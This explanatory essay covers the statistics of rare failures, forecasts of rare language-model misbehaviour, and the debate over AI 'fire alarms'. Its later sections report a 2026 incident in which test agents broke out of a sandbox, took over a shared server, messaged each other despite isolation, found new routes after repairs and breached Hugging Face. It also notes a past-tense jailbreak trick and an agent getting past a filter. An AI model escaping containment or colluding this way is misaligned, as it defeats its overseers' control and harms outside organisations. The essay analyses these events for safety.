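The formula matters most when the claimed risk is extremely small. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research (2017)* reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that a black hole made at the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. Even if the argument had only a one-in-a-billion chance of being flawed, the 10^−40 would add almost nothing to the overall estimate, which would depend on how dangerous the collider was if the argument failed.

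A flawed argument can still reach the right conclusion. A safety analysis for an earlier American collider estimated a chance of under two in a billion per year that it would produce a particle that destroyed the Earth. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give the whole argument about a 0.3% chance of containing an error. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The analysis had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. When they corrected for this, the estimated risk fell to below one in a trillion per year.

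The formula's weak point is that it depends on P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails, but can't supply its value. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what value to use for the Large Hadron Collider. In the one-in-a-billion example, raising this probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 raises the total risk from one in a million to one in 10,000, so people need to argue about which value is right.

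A second safety argument can help if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, there is only a 1 in 1,000,000 chance that both are. But suppose Osprey's developer argues that the model can't get out of its test network, and that staff would notice if it tried. If both claims are based on tests in which Osprey recognised that people were watching, they could easily both be wrong for the same reason.

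### No failures in 10,000 trials

A clean record puts a maximum on a system's failure rate, by the same reasoning that gave a minimum strength for the program that won 20 games out of 20. After n uses without a failure, the maximum is about 3/n, because a system that failed at that rate would have only a (1 − 3/n)^n ≈ e^−3 ≈ 5% chance of no failures in n uses. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

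After 10,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true rate could also be zero, since 0.03% is only an upper limit. To lower that limit to one failure per billion uses, testers would need three billion trials without a failure.

The trials have to be independent, which is easy to get wrong. Boeing's 150,000 cycles without a major crack would limit the failure rate to 1 in 50,000 per flight if they were independent, but they were all on one half-fuselage. As a test of whether a 737 will last its design life, that is a single trial, and one success in one trial rules out only failure rates above 95%. Boeing's engineers were relying mostly on their understanding of metal fatigue to rule out lower rates.

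### Failures seen only once

A log of past failures can also show how many kinds of failure are probably still missing from it. The mathematician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, developing an idea that Alan Turing had used in wartime codebreaking. If N is the number of failures in the log and N₁ is the number whose kind appears only once, the Good–Turing estimate is

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ N₁/N.

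If 18 of 200 logged failures are each the only one of their kind, about 9% of the next failures will be of new kinds. We can see why by removing each failure from the log in turn and looking for its kind among the other 199. We won't find it for 18 of the 200, so 9% of these failures would have been new to someone who had seen all the others.

By the same estimate, a developer who fixed every kind of failure in this log would prevent at most about 91% of future failures, and the rest would be of kinds that nobody had recorded.

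The answer depends on how people sort the failures. Counting every wrong answer by an AI model as one kind leaves few kinds that occur only once, while sorting wrong answers by subject may reveal dozens. The log also leaves out failures that nobody noticed. The 9% doesn't measure severity, so the next new kind could be a misspelt name or a leaked password.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

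AI developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but the public may send it billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, try to forecast behaviour at the larger scale from tests at the smaller one. They use the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that gets a harmless answer in one test might get a harmful one once in 10,000 attempts. They call a query's chance of getting a harmful answer its elicitation probability.

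The method looks at the few queries that come closest to succeeding. If p is the elicitation probability of the most effective query among n, they find that

−ln p ≈ c × n^(−k),

where c and k are constants that they fit to the ten most effective queries in a small test. As n grows, −ln p shrinks by a steady factor, so p rises. In an invented example, the best of 100 queries works 0.01% of the time, and each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by 0.75. The best of 1,000 queries will then work about 0.1% of the time, the best of 10,000 about 0.6%, and the best of 100,000 about 2%. A tester who tried each of the first 100 queries once would probably see no harmful answers at all.

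Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast how effective the best of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their settings, that share fell to 72%, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been huge. In most of these, both the forecast and the actual probability were tiny. A forecast that is too low gives developers false reassurance. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

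These tests mostly measured the probability of one particular sentence, which took little computation, but an attacker would accept any wording that worked. A smaller test used complete answers, and the method correctly predicted whether the best query would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases.

The researchers also gave a model up to 100,000 standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. In the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the small sample had led the model to prefer the bad option, the error was 14 points, only slightly better than the simpler method's 18. A model's answers to such questions may differ from what it would do in real work.

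The longest forecasts covered about a thousandfold increase in queries. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue over the millionfold increase from 1,000 test queries to a billion, but they did not test it that far. The method also requires someone to name the behaviour first. It can show that a named failure will be more common than tests suggest, but it can't identify failures nobody has thought of.

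### When the system, its users or its surroundings change

The rule of three, the Good–Turing estimate and the method of Jones and colleagues all treat past uses as a random sample of future ones. Jones and colleagues did not test their method on changed users or settings.

A company can make its failure records out of date by changing the system. If it lets a chatbot send emails, a log of 200 failures from before the change contains no misdirected emails, and the company can't use the number of failures seen only once to estimate how many misdirected emails there will be.

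Users change too, especially those looking for a weakness. A developer could have recorded 10,000 correct refusals before anyone thought of phrasing harmful requests in the past tense. Once somebody found the trick, anyone who heard about it could use it. Attackers choose each query for its chance of succeeding, so their next query is not a random draw from earlier ones.

A small change in how people use a system can outweigh everything the trials established. Suppose 10,000 clean trials have limited the failure rate to 0.03%, and then 1% of uses shift to a new kind that fails 10% of the time. The overall rate could then be

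0.99 × 0.03% + 0.01 × 10% ≈ 0.13%,

or 1.3 million failures in a billion uses instead of 300,000. More trials of the old kind would not have revealed this.

The formula from Ord and colleagues can account for such changes, because "future uses will resemble the trials" can be one of the claims in A. People must judge how likely that claim is to be false and how bad things would be if it were. They have decades of records to help them do this for an aluminium airliner on a familiar route, but much less evidence for a new AI model.

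Developers can limit the damage by releasing a system in stages. After n uses without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3/n, so the next 10n uses should bring no more than about 30 failures. Going straight from 10,000 uses to a billion could bring about 300,000. This reasoning works only if each stage resembles the next, which may not hold if attackers ignore a system until many people depend on it. Thirty failures may also be far too many if one could be catastrophic, and the developer then needs a margin like the one Ogle left for his aircraft, such as keeping the model off live networks.

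## Why are visible warning signs not acted on?

William Ogle set his safe distances before the Bravo test, when there was no evidence yet that the bomb would exceed its forecast. Many people would rather wait for a clear sign of danger. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that there will be no such sign with advanced AI, or none that people will agree on in time.

Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is much weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door, since most alarms are false. Yet people who leave when they hear an alarm may stay in their seats when they see smoke. He thinks this is because an alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. He expected the signs of advanced AI to be like smoke, always open to argument, with nothing to make it socially safe to react.

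### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky relied on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room and then let smoke in through a vent. Of 24 students who sat alone, 18 (75%) reported it. Ten others each sat with two actors who went on writing, and only one of the ten reported it. The other nine coughed, rubbed their eyes and carried on with the questionnaire. If the actors' presence made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

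Latané and Darley also ran eight groups of three real participants. If each person had been as likely to report the smoke as the students who sat alone, at least one would have reported it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone reported it in only three of the eight.

The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which each person stays calm because the others look calm, though many are privately worried. The participants' accounts fit this less well. *Beyond fire alarms* (Grace, 2021) notes that those who stayed in the smoke did not admit to hiding any fear. They said they had taken the smoke for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two suspected a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Nearly all denied that the other people had influenced them.

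People can be wrong about why they stayed calm, but these answers allow another explanation, that each person takes the others' calm as evidence that there is no fire. A group could then wrongly conclude that it is safe without anybody feeling embarrassed. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because people who fear embarrassment need permission to react, while people who have misread the situation need better evidence. Grace adds that the groups were correct, since nothing was burning.

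*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled studies of more than 7,700 people and confirmed that people are less likely to help when others are present, but not in certain dangerous emergencies. In one such experiment, described in The Psychologist, participants saw a man turn violent towards a woman. When the man was small and thin, 50% of those sitting alone went to help, compared with 6% of those who had company. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%. The presence of others seems to hold people back mainly when they can still tell themselves that nothing serious is happening.

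It also matters whether people can see each other's reactions. In experiments where bystanders could not, reviewers estimated that at least one member of a group helped about 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people who were alone. Each person in such a group may still be less likely to help than someone alone.

### Will the signs stay ambiguous?

If people respond to obvious danger even when others are present, Yudkowsky's argument depends on the danger from AI never becoming obvious. One of several reasons he gave to expect this is that when a machine achieves something impressive, people learn partly that machines have improved and partly that the task was easier than it looked. The earliest achievements tend to be in tasks whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Deep Blue, for example, won at chess using methods that turned out to have little use elsewhere. After each new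 achievement, sceptics can reasonably say that this task, too, was easier than it looked.

Yudkowsky also examined what leading researchers said would convince them that human-level AI was near. Some wanted to see how to build it with the tools they had. Others would believe it when their work stopped feeling difficult, or when a machine impressed them in conversation. He replied that researchers would see how to build it only when somebody was about to do so, and that their work would never stop feeling difficult because companies pay them to do what is still hard.

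At a conference where most of a panel agreed that human-level AI was very far off, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked the panellists to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said a robot could not empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other said AI would not score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense. Scores were then between 50 and 60%. Within months a new method reached about 70%, which was still below the predicted limit but much closer to it.

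A simple model makes his claim about ambiguity precise. Suppose the final discovery has a one in 20 chance of happening each year, whatever has happened before. The expected wait is then 20 years at the start, after a decade without success, and on the day before the discovery. If AI progressed like this, nobody could tell when the final discovery was close.

Forecasts of advanced AI have moved much closer, although Yudkowsky expected opinion to stay much the same until very near the end. In 2016, the AI Impacts panel put machines that could do every task better than people 45 years away. By December 2024, the estimate was only about 18 years. These dates may be wrong, but researchers clearly think they have learned something in between. Yudkowsky was more accurate in expecting sceptics to keep objecting. The objection he imagined them making in the final years, that no AI could hold a sensible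 conversation, is already out of date, but people still disagree about how close advanced AI is.

### Do fire alarms work the way Yudkowsky thought?

Katja Grace accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious in public, but she doubts that they are waiting for an alarm or that alarms solve the problem. She describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a fire alarm also rang, and people sitting with actors still did not leave. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for somebody in authority to tell them to leave. *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments* describes a more controlled test, in which people were less likely to leave the room if a companion ignored the alarm and more likely to leave if the companion did.

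Grace also discusses the 1979 fire at a Woolworths shop in Britain, which killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant. By some accounts, diners had been reluctant to leave before finishing their meals or paying. She is unsure how much this contributed to the deaths, since the alarm may have come too late to save them.

When alarms do get people out, she thinks they work mostly for ordinary reasons. They wake people who are asleep, the noise is unpleasant, and in a school or dormitory somebody will be angry with anyone who stays. An alarm also lets nervous people cite something other than their own judgement. Striking evidence can do the same, even if people don't all see it at once.

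In her account, groups usually recognise a danger in steps. One person asks whether anyone can smell something, another agrees, and a third goes to look. In one of her examples, small groups of scientists first worried about the ozone layer, then a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences supported them, and bans on the gases responsible followed. In another, a few people's worry about experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms grew into an international conference at Asilomar, though other scientists objected until the end.

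These cases show that societies can act on a risk without an alarm. They are weaker evidence that societies will act fast enough, because the ozone layer thinned over decades and people could keep measuring it while they argued. Grace herself says it is not obvious that this process can meet the challenge of AI.

So Yudkowsky was probably wrong about how fire alarms work, and too pessimistic about how far opinion could move without one. But his objection to people who put off preparing until an unspecified sign appears still holds. Unless they name the sign and say what they will do when they see it, they can always decide that the latest event was not it. He suggests that someone who hesitates to act on a 50% chance of advanced AI within some number of years can check her motives by imagining that everybody else accepted the same figure and agreed on the right response. If acting would then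 feel easy, she was hesitating because of the lack of agreement rather than the odds.

### What OpenAI's staff noticed before the breach

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, followed weeks of smaller warning signs. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet. The agents could get software only from an internal server that they all shared. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the following dates.

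| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 May | During training, agents face tasks that need files they cannot reach. One tries to get to the internet through the shared server and fails. Others leave notes on the server asking for files, and these grow into a message board. |
| 26 May | Agents get onto the internet through the server. Around the same time, an internal team sees an agent using the message board and sees forbidden internet access. |
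| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a hacking test that is using the message board. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' heavy use crashes the server. Responders find that agents have taken control of it, and they take it offline. |
| 7 July | After repairs, OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by another route. |
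| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion. |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity inside its own network. |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible, informs Hugging Face and begins to contain them. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

Someone at OpenAI saw agents breaking the rules 55 days before the company contained them. OpenAI detected the suspicious activity eight days after the break-in began and three days after the victim announced it.

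The alert of 27 June was easy to explain away because responders who trace hacking activity to a hacking test have an innocent explanation for it. The location of the hacking should have worried them, since the agents were supposed to attack targets inside their own test, not the company's network.

The discovery of 5 July was harder to explain away, and responders shut the server down the same day. But they treated the problem as a faulty server. OpenAI removed the password that the agents had shared, blocked the routes they had used and reported the flaw to the server's maker. It then resumed the tests despite the agents' behaviour, and agents were back on the internet a day later. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not yet know of the message board, which a different team had seen in May, or understand why communication between agents mattered.

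The people who had seen the pieces of evidence had not put them together, and no rule required anyone to stop a test when an agent escaped from it. These two simpler faults explain more than pluralistic ignorance does. OpenAI's account gives little reason to suspect pluralistic ignorance, because it does not describe staff who were privately alarmed and kept quiet. Without a rule, the on-call staff had to weigh a certain interruption against a danger they could not picture. If a break-in would do a hundred times as much harm as a needless stop, then by the threshold for warnings given earlier, they should have stopped the test once the probability of a break-in reached about 1%.

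Warning signs are easier to recognise afterwards. An incident report identifies the alerts that mattered, but the responders saw them among all their other work. Judging the responders fairly requires knowing how many similar alerts had turned out not to matter. OpenAI says only that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### How much could OpenAI have foreseen?

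Epoch AI based its argument that the attack was foreseeable partly on tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that the model could consistently take over a simulated company network, a task that would take human experts several working days. The security company Irregular had reported that the model found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices. Epoch's index of hacking skill also supported this argument.

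The behaviour also had a precedent. According to Epoch, the institute had recently described a model given an impossible hacking challenge by mistake. The model tried to get into the system running the test, which set off a security alert. OpenAI's agents did much the same in May when their tasks depended on files they could not reach. OpenAI could therefore have foreseen that its models were able to break out and that an impossible task might lead them to try.

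The supervision had not kept up with the models. OpenAI switches off some safeguards in these tests because it cannot measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to try. This narrows the elicitation gap but makes the tests more dangerous, so they need stronger containment. OpenAI explains that it had balanced security against usefulness according to the threats it understood at the time. It also reports that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but it was not using them where its most capable model was running.

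METR, an outside investigator, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. No employee could have read that many messages as they arrived, but a simple program could have alerted staff that isolated agents were exchanging messages.

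The delay may also have made matters worse because OpenAI's unreleased research model, which did most of the damage, went through some of its training while the message board and the internet access existed. If using them helped it complete tasks, training could have rewarded it for doing so. OpenAI's chronology is consistent with this but does not establish that the model learned to use them during that training.

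Epoch is therefore right about the capability. But knowing what a model can do protects people only if it changes how the model is confined, and here the company that knew also ran the sandbox.

### Why people discount a developer's warning

A company that discloses that its AI broke into another company's systems on its own is also telling people that its AI is very capable. Investors and customers may take the disclosure as an advertisement, and rivals may suspect the company of seeking favourable rules. Observers who treat it as marketing are responding to a real conflict of interest.

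How far listeners should discount a developer's warning depends on how often the developer would warn if there were no danger. For example, a listener might put the chance of a danger at 20% and expect the developer to warn about it 90% of the time if it were real. If the developer would also warn 60% of the time when there was no danger, because warnings attract attention, its warning should raise the listener's estimate only to 27%. A warning from an outside body that is equally likely to warn of a real danger, but would warn only 10% of the time when there was none, should raise the estimate to 69%.

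The marketing explanation is weak in the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face had no reason to flatter OpenAI's models, and it reported the intrusion five days before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI also admitted that it had lost control of a test and that its staff had missed earlier signs. Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour. A listener can accept that the event took place and still be suspicious of how OpenAI described it, for instance of its emphasis on the model's skill over its own lapses.

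A warning is harder to check when no one has been harmed yet. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs on many subjects, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Headlines called the model too dangerous to release. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and others complained that they could not judge the danger of a model they could not examine. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. Two researchers from Brown University also published their own version of the full model in August. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

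OpenAI warned only that GPT-2 could be misused, and it presented the staged release partly as practice for stronger models. The warning looks like a false alarm about GPT-2 itself, because no wave of harm followed the full release. The months of limited release are little evidence either way, since the precaution may have prevented some misuse. Swindlers and spammers did later use language models, but much better ones than GPT-2. The precaution kept the full model from independent researchers for nine months. The damage to developers' credibility may have been greater, since anyone who wants to dismiss a new warning can point to GPT-2.

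In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly against alarm. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because people and organisations took that long to adapt. They expect AI to be kept under control by ordinary methods, such as limiting a system's access, monitoring it and building in automatic shut-offs. They think a false alarm can do lasting damage by prompting rules that confine AI to a few companies, which leaves everyone else less able to understand it and defend against it.

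The breach supports part of this view. Many agents shared one password, nobody was watching an important server, and reports did not reach the people in charge. Security engineers have known for years how to deal with each of these faults, and most of OpenAI's plan of action consists of such repairs, including tighter network access, regular security testing and better alerts. The agents' response to the repairs fits the view less well. An ordinary program stays blocked when an engineer closes the route it uses, but OpenAI's agents found another route within days and passed what they learned to other agents. Ordinary controls may still be enough, but people have to design them against agents that search for gaps.

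### Did the breach work as an alarm?

The breach did change the developers' behaviour. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic revealed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused training aimed at its products for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

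It is hard to say how much of this was due to the breach, because OpenAI's worry that GPT-6 Astra might be at its Critical level for hacking was a reason to slow down anyway. The pauses were also short, and by 3 September OpenAI had begun releasing Astra to selected organisations.

A smaller incident of the same kind followed on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter and put questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run. It then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, and said it would resume training only when confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause instead to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after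 internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says that later in September the company shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

OpenAI's response improved somewhat between June and September. In June, the staff on call let a test continue after agents had misused the network. In September, OpenAI stopped the run and much else, even though the agent had done less. But the filter had still failed, two months after the company promised stronger containment.

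The heads of AI companies became more willing to say in public that progress might be too fast. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to pace its work and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and made the same promise, which led to OpenAI's agreements with four organisations in November. Yudkowsky had expected people in their position to keep mocking such worries almost to the end. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came closer to that expectation. He implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, though he also said that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security.

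Governments did less. They held back from binding rules but took some other steps. By 14 September Donald Trump had rejected guardrails on AI, saying the only one it needed was a strong and smart president (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026). The British government's list of its AI plans that month included no bill on the most capable models. Two weeks later Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and not enforceable in court. The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

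This pattern is closer to Grace's account than to Yudkowsky's. Concern rose in steps, and each person who spoke up made it easier for the next to do so. But the breach did not give people shared knowledge of what to do, which Yudkowsky thought an alarm would have to provide. People who had called for a slowdown saw the breach as a reason for one, while people who regard AI as a normal technology could see it as the result of a badly run server.

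Grace draws a practical lesson from the fact that people built fire alarms and decided, in a calm moment, that everyone should leave when they ring. Someone who writes a cautious policy months ahead does not look frightened, and neither does the person who later follows it, because she is only doing her job. For tests of AI agents, such a policy might say that any unexplained internet access, or any message between agents that should be isolated, stops the run until a named person can account for it. A rule like that would have stopped the agents on 26 May, when an internal team saw both kinds of activity.

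It would also stop many harmless runs, and staff would be tempted to loosen it after the first few dozen. However, the technicians who detected the first Soviet atomic test had kept checking after more false alerts than that.
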